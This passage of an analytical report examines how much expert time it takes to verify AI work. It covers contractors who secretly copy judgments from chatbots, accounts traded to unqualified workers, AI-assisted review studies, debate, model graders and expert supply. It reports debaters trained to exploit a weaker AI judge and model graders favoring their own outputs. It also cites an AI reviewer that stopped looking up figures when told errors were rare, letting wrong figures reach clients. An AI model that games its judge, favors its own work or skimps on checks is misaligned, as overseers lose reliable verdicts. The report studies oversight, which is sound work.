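| Code, recommended ceiling (AgileConnection) | 400–500 lines an hour | Falls at higher speeds | 173–216 |
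| Code, authors' own review, avionics (Nichols) | 709 lines an hour | 14%, all from the analysis tool | 122 |
| Text, formal inspection of documents | 300 words an hour | Not published | 2,160 |
| Text, correcting machine translation | About 650 words an hour | Not published | 1,000 |
| Text, revising a human translation | About 1,000 words an hour | Not published | 650 |
| Text, proofreading | About 2,500 words an hour | Slips only | 260 |
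| Mathematics, referee who follows the whole proof | 40 hours a manuscript (assumed) | Not published | 1,720 |
| Mathematics, median review in any field | 5 hours a manuscript | Not published | 215 |
| Mathematics, formal proof, reader checks the statement | 2 hours a manuscript (assumed) | Proof checker covers every step | 86 |

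## Undisclosed AI use and false credentials among paid experts

The hour counts so far assume that a qualified person spent every paid hour judging the work. That is wrong when a qualified person has a chatbot do the judging and submits its answer, or when the person judging lacks the qualification the client is paying for. A sound hour is a paid hour in which a qualified person did the judging. The two failures need different remedies. A license check won't stop a real doctor from pasting the case into ChatGPT, and software that records a contractor's screen can't show whether the contractor went to medical school.

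### Qualified people who pass the work to a chatbot

The first measurements date from the summer of 2023 and concern crowd workers, who do small online jobs that need no special training. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers. To detect AI-made summaries, they trained a classifier on summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed and summaries ChatGPT wrote. The classifier was 99% accurate on examples not used in training, while GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, caught only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. The classifier marked 21 of the workers' 46 summaries (46%) as AI-made, or 15 (33%) at a stricter threshold. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure runs from 20% to 45%.

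A few weeks later the team repeated the task on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, and about a third of 168 summaries looked AI-made (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). They then split 720 workers into nine groups, varying how firmly the instructions discouraged AI and how hard it was to copy the text. The share fell from 27.6% with no restrictions to 15.9% when the instructions ruled out AI and the abstract appeared as an image. Simple signs, such as an impossibly short working time, identified 31 workers who had almost certainly used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it when asked.

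These figures don't apply to specialists in 2026. The researchers chose a summarizing task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and they paid about $15 an hour or less. Specialists paid $100 an hour have more to lose if a vendor catches them using AI, but today's models are far more capable of doing their work.

Scientific peer review is a closer comparison to expert grading, because reviewers are specialists who judge other people's work. A Stanford team led by Weixin Liang estimated in 2024 that AI had written or heavily rewritten 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. In 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, classified about 21% of the reviews for another AI conference as entirely AI-written. Reviewers are unpaid, so graders paid by the hour may behave differently. AI-written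 text also doesn't prove that a model reached the verdict.

*AgenTag* (2026) presents a classifier that separates software developers' pull requests from those written by AI coding agents. Of the 40 pull requests labeled as human that looked most like an agent's work, 14 openly stated that AI had helped. The paper concludes that at least 5% of the pull requests labeled as human in such data are mislabeled, and probably more. These developers had not promised to work without AI, so the 5% reflects how common AI use is and how easily a dataset misses it, rather than cheating.

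The evidence on people who train frontier models comes from interviews and vendors' statements. According to Mint, which gives no number, a Mercor spokeswoman acknowledged in early 2026 that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. In September 2026 Cox, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported for 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* adds that two of the three contractors interviewed knew of such dismissals, and that a single project can involve more than 10,000 people. One of them said that vendors had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Mercor said its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches. The number of people caught depends on how hard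 a vendor looks, so it doesn't measure how many do it.

Time pressure seems to be a common motive. In a feature carried by 凤凰网, the retail specialist whose time limit fell from eight hours to 3.5 said she switched off the tracking software, gave her draft request to Copilot and ChatGPT, and asked how to change it so that they would fail. She then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded AI-written and had it rewritten if it did. In HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which reports interviews by New Scientist, a trainer called Carol says she first used AI to check her work for breaches of the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. She now uses one model to write a scenario and another to produce the accompanying files.

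### People who lack the qualification

The best-documented case involves Scale AI, whose "Bulba Experts" program was supposed to employ authorities in the relevant fields to produce training data for Google. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes internal documents that Inc. obtained, covering March 2023 to April 2024. They describe contributors submitting gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT. A former manager who reviewed the work said that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that Scale once assigned 800 "spammers" to the team. Scale disputed the story and said it removed spam before customers saw it. Neither side said what share of the bad work reached customers, and the documents predate the current wave of highly paid specialist work.

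Checking an applicant's identity doesn't guarantee that the same person does the work afterward. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade accounts on Outlier, a Scale-owned platform that pays much more in rich countries than in poor ones. One trader, who claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day, wanted to open an account with a Spanish resident's phone number and photo ID. The reporters stopped before uploading an ID, so they didn't learn whether Outlier would have approved the account. Another trader took their payment for an account, kept asking for more money and never delivered it, so some of these offers are scams.

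The reporters also advertised for someone to work on an account for 40% of its earnings, and heard from several people in Kenya. One said he already worked on a Canadian's account for half the pay. Some of these workers may be good at the job, since one claimed expertise in solving mathematical problems, but the client has no way to tell, and the degree on the account belongs to someone else. Outlier said that every contributor must pass identity verification and it investigates suspicious accounts. Another Kenyan said the company had blocked 40 of his accounts.

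In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean IT workers get jobs at 309 US companies under stolen American identities. These were ordinary IT jobs, but the companies hired remotely, as data vendors do.

### What the defenses cost

License checks are cheap and work well for doctors and lawyers, whose names appear in official registers, but no register exists for retail specialists, management consultants or screenwriters. Identity checks require applicants to hand over a photo ID and tax number. Banning software that hides a user's location also excludes honest people who use it for privacy. According to Landymore, Scale's memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela, which would also have excluded any real experts there.

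AI interviews are cheap for the vendor but take up a lot of applicants' time. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. If each spends 20 minutes on the process, applicants together spend 17 to 33 unpaid hours for every expert accepted. The interviewing systems also analyze pacing, enunciation and filler words, which have little to do with medical or legal judgment and could count against people speaking a second language. On Reddit, applicants with doctorates say they can't see why some people pass and others don't, though people who fail an interview are not neutral.

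Tracking software records working time to the second. Mercor uses a program called Insightful, which monitors everything a contractor does on the computer and prompts them to confirm they are still working after a few minutes without typing, according to 凤凰网. The software can't distinguish reading a long case from doing nothing, so experts who read carefully have a reason to hurry. Some vendors take screenshots at random moments. A former trainer who was promoted to catching AI use told New Scientist that he could see ChatGPT open in other tabs. Neither method can detect AI use on a phone. Both can capture patient records or client files if the expert uses the same computer for their main job.

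Planted questions, whose answers the vendor already knows, catch contractors who don't try. One contractor told 404 Media that they sometimes chose answers at random or picked the worst one on purpose. Suppose a vendor plants ten comparisons between two answers and requires eight correct. A contractor who guesses passes about 5% of the time, but an honest expert who is right 80% of the time fails about 32% of the time. Someone who copies from a model with the same accuracy passes as often as the honest expert. If each planted question takes 109 minutes, as a GDPval judgment does, ten take about 18 hours and cost the client about $3,100 per expert at $171 an hour.

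Automatic detectors wrongly flag a lot of honest work when cheating is uncommon. *AgenTag* reaches an F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of AI-written work found with the share of flagged work that is AI-written. A detector that catches 89% of AI-written work and wrongly flags 11% of honest work would score about the same on the balanced test sets. If 200 of 1,000 judgments are AI-written, it flags 178 of them along with 88 honest ones, so a third of the flagged judgments are honest. If only 50 are AI-written, about 70% of the flagged judgments are honest. Text detectors also can't check a judgment that is only a score or a choice between two answers, because it contains no text to analyze.

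Reviewers of OpenAI contractors' work may not use AI detectors because they are unreliable, International Business Times reports, and look instead for repetitive phrasing, frequent em dashes and unusually fast work. They also may not tell a colleague why they suspect AI use, since that would help cheaters hide it. An honest contractor who writes quickly and uses many dashes therefore can't answer the accusation. Kimberly Gasuras, a reporter for 24 years, lost her account on a freelance writing platform over AI use that she denies, according to Germain's *AI Detectors Get It Wrong. Writers Are Being Fired Anyway*. She had begun spending unpaid time running her own articles through detectors before submitting them.

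### From paid hours to sound hours

If the two failures are independent of each other, the discount is

**sound hours = paid hours × (1 − share copied from a model) × (1 − share done by unqualified people)**

If contractors copy a fifth of their judgments from AI and bill the usual time for them, 1,000 paid hours yield 800 hours of sound work. If unqualified people also do 5% of the work, 760 remain. The table leaves out unqualified workers and assumes the client pays $171 an hour. Its 20% copying rate is an assumption, and its other copying rates come from groups other than paid specialists.

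| Share of paid hours copied | Sound hours per 1,000 paid | Paid hours needed for 1,000 sound | Client's price per sound hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (*AgenTag*'s lower bound for pull requests) | 950 | 1,053 | $180 |
| 16% (Prolific, with restrictions) | 840 | 1,190 | $204 |
| 20% (assumed) | 800 | 1,250 | $214 |
| 33% (Mechanical Turk, stricter threshold) | 670 | 1,493 | $255 |

Copied judgments may take up fewer hours than their number suggests. If an honest judgment takes 109 minutes and contractors bill only 20 for a copied one, a fifth of the judgments accounts for 4% of the paid hours. The client loses little money, but a model still produced a fifth of the verdicts. Contractors who know that speed arouses suspicion will probably bill the full time. Unpaid work makes the recorded hours too low. If it adds a tenth to the 800 hours, the true figure is 880.

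By the same formula, cutting the copied share from 20% to 10% raises the sound hours from 800 to 900. A defense that does this increases sound hours as long as it uses less than about 11% of the paid hours. The restrictions on Prolific nearly halved AI use and took almost none of the paid hours.

The discount treats a copied judgment as worthless, which slightly understates its value, since the judgment may well be right. But the client could have bought it directly from an AI model for much less. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that ChatGPT labeled tweets and news articles about 25 percentage points more accurately than crowd workers, at under $0.003 per label. A harder judgment might use half a million tokens, which would cost $7.50 at $15 per million, compared with about $310 for an expert judgment that takes as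 long as one in GDPval.

A more dramatic worry is model collapse, in which models trained on AI output get steadily worse. Mark Lee of the University of Birmingham told New Scientist that this probably isn't happening, because even 10% human data is enough to prevent it. If he is right, the main loss is that clients don't get the expert judgment they paid for.

### When judges agree because they asked the same model

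Paying for three judges helps only if their mistakes are independent, and judges who copy from the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose each item is either acceptable or not, and that honest judges and the model are each right 80% of the time.

| Share of judgments copied | All three judges agree | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52% | 90% | 1.5% |
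| 20% | 54% | 89% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 64% | 85% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 20% |

At 20% the damage is small, because two judges on the same item seldom both copy. As copying spreads, agreement rises while accuracy falls, so a client who watches only the agreement rate would think quality was improving. The vendor may also punish an honest judge for giving the right answer when the other two copy the same wrong one. The figures would be worse if the judges consulted the model whose work they were grading, since it is likely to rate its own mistakes as correct.

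### Open use of AI

A blanket ban also has drawbacks. On Prolific, summaries that looked AI-made kept 40% of the key terms from the original abstract, against 31% for those that looked human. Even among summaries that looked human, those by workers who had read a direct request not to use AI kept 6.2% fewer key terms than the rest. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against equating AI use with cheating, since help from a model may sometimes be what a client needs. They also found that the AI-made summaries were much more alike, which makes them less useful as a sample of how people think, even though each one is better. The rules for OpenAI's reviewers ban even Grammarly and AI translation, although a specialist who writes in a second language could use both and still make all the judgments.

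Whether AI helps an expert or replaces one depends on who reaches the verdict and whether the client knows how it was reached. A physician grading a cancer treatment plan might ask a chatbot to find the relevant passage in the current guidelines, read it, and then score the plan. Another might paste in the plan, ask for the five scores, and submit them. Only the first physician could explain the scores and notice if the chatbot had cited last year's guidelines.

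Disclosure matters even when the expert does everything right, because a client who knows which judgments used AI can assign different models to different judges, or leave those judgments out of a test meant to be independent of AI. Strict bans can make people more reluctant to admit what they used, as Veselovsky and colleagues point out. A vendor could instead have experts record their own verdict before they consult a model, and then any change. This takes a few more minutes per judgment and lets the client see how often the model changed an expert's mind.

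## Whether AI assistance can cut checking time fast enough

An expert who openly uses a model to find a passage in a file or list possible errors may reach a sound verdict in less time. The assistance factor in the identity represents that saving. But checking time may grow as tasks get longer. If it does, a fixed saving only delays the growth in expert hours, and the help has to keep improving to hold them steady.

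### The break-even condition

With AI help, the expert time for one judgment is

**expert time = k × T^e ÷ A**

where T is the completion time of the task, e is the checking exponent and A is the assistance factor. This stays constant only if A grows as fast as T^e. If task length doubles every d months, T^e doubles every d ÷ e months, and A has to double just as often. Suppose that tasks double in length every four months.

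| Checking exponent | A has to double every | A needed after one year | A needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 months | 8 | 64 |
| 1.2 | 3.3 months | 12 | 147 |

The last two columns show how many times longer each judgment will take if AI assistance doesn't improve. If A doubles once a year, the time per judgment still doubles every six months at an exponent of 1 and every two years at an exponent of 0.5.

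A is limited when AI assistance speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a physician spends 60% of the time searching the patient's record and 40% weighing the findings. A tool that makes the search instant gives a factor of 2.5, which covers 5.3 months of growth in task length at an exponent of 1 and 10.6 months at 0.5. After that, the tool has to speed up the weighing as well.

A also compares judgments of the same quality, so it must account for any accuracy lost as well as the time saved. Suppose an unaided expert takes 109 minutes and is right 80% of the time, and AI help cuts the time to 60 minutes but the accuracy to 70%. A majority vote of three aided experts with independent mistakes would be right 78% of the time, but it would take 180 minutes of expert time, 65% more than the unaided expert needs.

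### Critiques written by models

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, which is the kind of improvement the break-even condition requires. The results also suggested that models may be able to detect flaws that they don't mention in their critiques.

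In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

Both teams mainly reported how many flaws were found rather than how much time was saved. A critique can make a judge more accurate but also slower, because it adds to what the judge has to read. It can still save expert hours if the developer collects fewer judgments per item. One judge who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as a majority of three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time.

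### Experiments that timed the judges

The best recent measurement of both speed and accuracy comes from law. When a defendant doesn't answer a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for debt collection cases in Los Angeles, where a file averages about 55 pages, and describe it in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. For each of seven requirements, the assistant looks for evidence, makes a recommendation, and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original document.

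In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used the assistant were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. The gains were largest on requirements that took a lot of searching, where students spent up to 34% less time and made up to 62% fewer errors. Worledge and colleagues scored the students against labels they had collected beforehand, based on the majority verdict of three research assistants on each case.

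Even with this saving, courts might not cut their hours. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on a case, while the research assistants spent 14.1 minutes and would still need 10.4 after a 25.9% cut. An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found defects that should have blocked the judgment in 4%, and errors that called for an amendment in 32%. The court therefore has good reason to use the time saved for more careful review.

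*HANSEL*, a tool for checking the work of web-browsing agents, shows the user the few pages an agent relied on, with the agent's filters and searches still applied and the evidence highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong. Correct checks took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 seconds with an ordinary chat interface. Accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, participants submitted the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with the tool and 17 of 28 without it.

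Two small studies of labeling also found that AI help saved time. In *AIANO* (2026), 15 people labeled text for information retrieval, the technology behind search engines. With AI help, their median time fell from 10 minutes to 6, and the share of relevant material they found rose from 78% to 88%. In *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (2025), six experts looked for four risk factors in 28 reports. AI help saved them about 62 seconds per report, and their accuracy was 83.3% with help and 81.6% without. The experts worked without help first, so practice may explain some of the gain.

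*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) extends the use of critiques by having people judge critiques of critiques. On one English exam, people needed 22.4 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15.5 minutes to judge these second-level critiques. On mathematics questions, people who judged a small model's answers were right 53% of the time, while the model had been right 46% of the time. When people judged second-level critiques, they were right 56% of the time, which is an improvement but hardly reliable enough for training a model.

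AI assistance doesn't always save time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that AI suggestions did not speed up people labeling text on subjective questions, contrary to its advance prediction. The people given suggestions also had to rate each one, which may explain part of the result. An earlier study found that researchers coding qualitative data took longer with AI suggestions.

People may also redo the work even when they have help. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants overseeing an AI exam grader set out to grade every test themselves and compare their grades with the AI's. This takes the full grading time plus the time to compare, so the assistance factor falls below 1. Participants later proposed checking only critical cases, such as tests with zero or full marks, but this saves time by leaving the other tests unchecked.

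| Study | Time without help | Time with help | Speed gain | Accuracy | Months of task growth covered at e = 1 / e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues | — | 25.9% less | 1.35-fold | 6.0% higher | 1.7 / 3.5 |
| *HANSEL* | 168 seconds | 130 seconds | 1.29-fold | 82% against 75%, not significant | 1.5 / 2.9 |
| *AIANO* | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | 1.67-fold | More relevant material found | 2.9 / 5.9 |
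| *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* | 22.4 minutes | 15.5 minutes | 1.45-fold | Higher on mathematics | 2.1 / 4.3 |

The last column again assumes that task length doubles every four months. Even the largest saving in the table offsets only about three months of growth at an exponent of 1. All of these tasks were short, and nobody has shown whether the saving grows or shrinks when an unaided check takes a full day. None of the experiments measures how the saving changes from one generation of AI helpers to the next, so how fast A improves is unknown.

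### Debate and displays of evidence

Researchers who study debate mostly measure accuracy. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know less than either decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for three turns of up to 100 words.

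The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). With only two answers to choose from, 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but the judges had no expertise, and Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

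Reading a debate of up to 600 words takes up to about two and a half minutes at 250 words a minute, which probably makes judging a short claim slower. Debate could still reduce expert hours if it let a non-expert do an expert's job, but 57.6% accuracy is far too low for that. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but it multiplies the hours by the number of judges.

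Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though chance could explain that drop. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges with human personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate on disputed COVID-19 claims, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

AI assistance may also become less effective as the judged models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate did best at a fixed gap in ability between overseer and overseen, but the success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

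How much AI assistance helps depends heavily on what it shows the checker. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human fact-checkers judged claims that a model was unsure about. When they saw only the evidence the model had found, they were right on 79.3% of the claims the model had judged correctly, compared with 61.5% without help. On claims the model had judged incorrectly, they did no worse than without help. Some other displays helped more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they produced no overall gain.

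A similar difference shows up in law. Worledge and colleagues cite a test with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Both results suggest that AI help works better when it shows experts where to look and leaves the verdict to them. However, the most time this kind of help could save is also smaller, because it speeds up only the search.

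### A model in place of the expert

A developer can avoid expert time altogether by having a model judge the work. For GDPval, OpenAI trained a grader based on GPT-5 to compare a model's work with a professional's, as the human experts did. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if it favors the model's work, 0 if it favors the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and they define agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

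The five-point gap looks small partly because the experts often disagree. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that there are no ties, and that mistakes are independent. Two experts who are each right with probability a then agree

**a² + (1 − a)²**

of the time. Agreement of 70.8% implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time, and 65.7% agreement with such an expert implies that the grader is right about 74% of the time. The grader's error rate would be 26% against the expert's 18%, or nearly half as high again. A majority of three independent experts would be right about 92% of the time, while running the same grader three times would mostly repeat its mistakes.

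Agreement is also easy to reach when one side usually wins. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time. If there were no ties, a grader that always chose the professional's work would agree with the experts on GPT-4o 87.5% of the time without reading anything. Agreement was highest for the weaker models. The grader did worst on strong OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues point to evidence that models often favor their own answers. A developer most needs a reliable grader for its newest model, but a grader built on the same model family is most likely to fail there.

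They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that need internet access or programming languages the grader can't run, and they don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts. Its agreement rate is high enough to track the average quality of thousands of pieces of work, or to notice a sharp drop between two versions of a model, but not to justify accepting a single legal memo because the grader ranked it higher.

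A developer can have the grader score everything while experts judge a random sample, which shows how often the grader is wrong and in which direction. Judging 400 items would take experts about 730 hours and would measure the agreement rate with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Sampling reduces the number of items judged, but each judgment still takes as long, so the break-even condition applies to the sample too. If checking time doubled, the 400 items would take about 1,450 hours.

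### Agents that check long work claim by claim

An expert given only a single verdict on a long report learns little about where the errors are. *VeriHarness* (October 2026) describes a system in which a model checks its own work piece by piece. The model attempts a task ten times. One checking agent looks for claims on which the attempts disagree, such as two different revenue figures, and consults the source files to settle them. Another looks for evidence against the claims on which every attempt agrees. The model then chooses the best attempt, revises it, and delivers it with a record of each claim, the check and the evidence.

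On five sets of professional tasks, this method raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score from 47.2 to 53.4 and Claude Opus 4.8's from 49.6 to 56.1. At these scores, an expert would still have plenty of errors to find. The expert could use the record to go straight to the unsettled claims instead of reading the whole report, but the researchers didn't measure human time, so any time saved is a guess.

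Skipping the settled claims would be risky. On tasks from *APEX-Agents*, 34% of the values that all ten of Opus 4.8's attempts agreed on were wrong. At that rate, if the attempts agreed on 70 of a report's 100 claims, an expert who read only the other 30 would miss about 24 errors, less any the checking agent had caught. That agent never rejected a correct value, but it missed many shared errors. In about 70% of those misses, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

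The model got better at checking as it collected instructions from its earlier failures. Starting with no instructions, it gained 11 points on *APEX-Agents* tasks it had not practiced on, and it did better still when it started from instructions written by people. The AI's help improved without a stronger model, but this required graded examples of failure, and experts had written the criteria for many of those grades.

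### The argument that verification can't keep up

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will fall further and further behind. Their model compares two costs for each task:

**cost to automate = complexity ÷ (computing power × knowledge)**

**cost to verify = hourly pay × feedback time ÷ experience**

Feedback time is how long the true outcome takes to emerge, from milliseconds for a programming error to years for an investment. Firms automate a task when a machine costs less than a person, and they can afford to verify it when checking costs less than the task is worth. The economists define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that firms automate minus the share they can afford to verify.

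They expect the cost to automate to keep falling, since doubling the computing power halves it. This premise is fairly safe for work that models can already do. But they acknowledge that complex tasks that depend on a company's unwritten knowledge can't be automated until someone collects it.

The premise about verification is weaker. The formula applies an expert's hourly pay to the whole feedback time, even though the expert works for only part of it. A GDPval grader spends 109 minutes on a business plan whether the business succeeds in one year or five. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula on the grounds that the expert stays liable until an error comes to light. Liability may well raise the price of a verdict, but it doesn't increase the hours an expert spends reaching it.

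The cost to verify also contains no computing power, so AI can't lower it directly. If the formula used checking time and included the assistance factor, it would become

**cost to verify = hourly pay × checking time ÷ (experience × A)**

With experience and pay unchanged, this cost stays level exactly when A keeps pace with checking time, which is the break-even condition. The conclusion that verification can't keep up therefore depends on an assumption about A, which the economists didn't measure. They do allow for tools that let experts see problems without a full check, and recommend investing heavily in them.

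Another premise is that experience might not make checking cheaper. An expert with twice the experience needs half the time, but if their hourly pay is 2.5 times as high, a judgment that would have cost $202 in pay costs $252. The developer then pays more for fewer expert hours.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to become scarcer, because AI takes over the junior work people learn from and experts' corrections become training data for automating more of their jobs. They point out that simulated practice could replace some of the lost training. The loss would take years to show up among senior specialists.

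Finally, they argue that firms will deploy unchecked work, because each firm keeps the gains while others bear much of the risk. If they are right, firms will check too little rather than demand an enormous number of expert hours. Hospitals and law firms, which pay for many of their own mistakes, have less reason to do this.

The argument is theoretical. Catalini and colleagues support it by noting that people could check the output of the first popular AI products, such as chat, images and short pieces of code, in seconds. But these products may also have come first because early models couldn't do longer tasks.

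### Faster verdicts and lower standards

The economists' warning about using AI to verify AI also applies to experts who use AI assistants. If the assistant makes the same mistakes as the model under review, or persuades the expert to accept them, checking time falls because the expert has stopped checking. This looks the same as a real gain when only working hours are logged.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of how much such a saving can cost, although the reviewer was itself an AI model. It reviewed drafts that contained a wrong figure 30% of the time. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it looked up at least one figure in all 40 reviews. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. The net effect on time is

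**net saving = checking time saved − extra errors × time each error costs**

The misled reviewer saved 21 minutes per draft, but each error lost 600 minutes under the assumptions in the instructions. The net loss was 0.225 × 600 − 21, or 114 minutes per draft. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake, so the errors came from too few lookups, not poor judgment.

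People show signs of the same problem. Participants rated their confidence at 6.05 out of 7 with *HANSEL* and 4.82 without it, but they caught only two more of the agent's wrong answers when they used it. Some accepted an answer once they saw that the agent had taken the expected steps, without asking whether those steps were right. In both studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people knew the AI was usually but not always right, and the tested ways of helping them judge its answers gave no overall advantage.

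Shared AI help can also make experts agree for the wrong reason. In a trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which was too small to settle the matter, four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, but the range shrank from five points to one.

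Persuasion becomes a bigger problem if developers train a model against the judge. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In their own panels of similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. This pattern reversed in diverse panels, which is a reason to vary the judges.

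The best reply to these worries is that developers can test assistance on cases with known answers. The Los Angeles study did this with its labels, and the HANSEL study did it by deliberately including wrong answers. If experts work faster with help and catch as many errors as they do without it, the time saving is real, whichever model provided the help.

Such a test has to be large to be convincing. If unaided experts are right 80% of the time, a developer needs about 790 judgments with help and 790 without to be reasonably sure that help lowers accuracy by no more than five points. At 109 minutes for an unaided judgment and half that with help, these judgments take about 2,150 hours. Having three experts establish the right answers to 200 cases takes another 1,090 hours. For a developer that buys 50,000 judgments a year, halving the time would save about 45,000 hours a year, so the whole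 test would take about 7% of one year's saving.

However, tests with known answers are possible only where experts can agree on the answers without AI assistance, which excludes the work that most needs it. Experts may also check harder in a test where half the answers are wrong than in a job where one in fifty is. And a test on eight-hour tasks doesn't show that assistance works on 16-hour ones. If task length doubles every four months and the developer repeats the test at each doubling, it needs three tests a year, which use up about a fifth of the hours saved.

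## Whether there are enough qualified experts

Any checking hours that AI help doesn't save must come from people. Whether there are enough of them depends on who counts as qualified: everyone with the right credential, only those willing to do this work at the pay on offer, or only those who can still catch the newest model's errors. Most professions have plenty of people with the credential, but those who can catch the errors are much harder to count, and there may be fewer of them with each new model.

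### People with the credential

The Federation of State Medical Boards counted about 1.04 million licensed physicians in the US in 2022. The American Bar Association puts the number of active lawyers at about 1.3 million, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put software developers at about 1.7 million in 2023. US universities award about 58,000 research doctorates a year, according to the National Science Foundation. More than 11,000 of these are in engineering, over 8,000 in the biological and biomedical sciences, and roughly 2,000 in mathematics and statistics.

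A small share of a large profession can supply a lot of time. If 2% of a million physicians worked five hours a week for 50 weeks a year, they would supply

**1,000,000 × 0.02 × 5 × 50 = 5 million hours a year**

That is 2,500 full-time years, enough for about 2.75 million judgments at GDPval's 109 minutes each. By Foody's count, Mercor's network worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, these physicians alone would supply half as many hours a year as Mercor does in all fields.

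Five hours a week is realistic for people who take part. Mercor was paying around 30,000 people early in the year, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). For that many people, 2.5 million hours a quarter averages 6.4 hours a week each, or less if the workforce had grown by then. The 2% is a guess, and each additional 1% of physicians adds 2.5 million hours.

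Narrow fields have far fewer experts. The index that mathematicians use to classify their papers has 63 main subjects. If the 2,000 new doctorates a year were spread evenly, each subject would gain about 32 people a year. If a third of them did research for 30 years, each subject would have about 300 active researchers in the US. In practice, the subjects vary widely in size.

| Group in the US | People | Hours a year if 2% work five hours a week | Judgments of 109 minutes |
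|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1.7 million | 8.5 million | 4.7 million |
| Lawyers | 1.3 million | 6.5 million | 3.6 million |
| Physicians | 1 million | 5 million | 2.75 million |
| Physicians in a subspecialty of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| Research mathematicians in one subject | About 300 | 1,500 | 830 |

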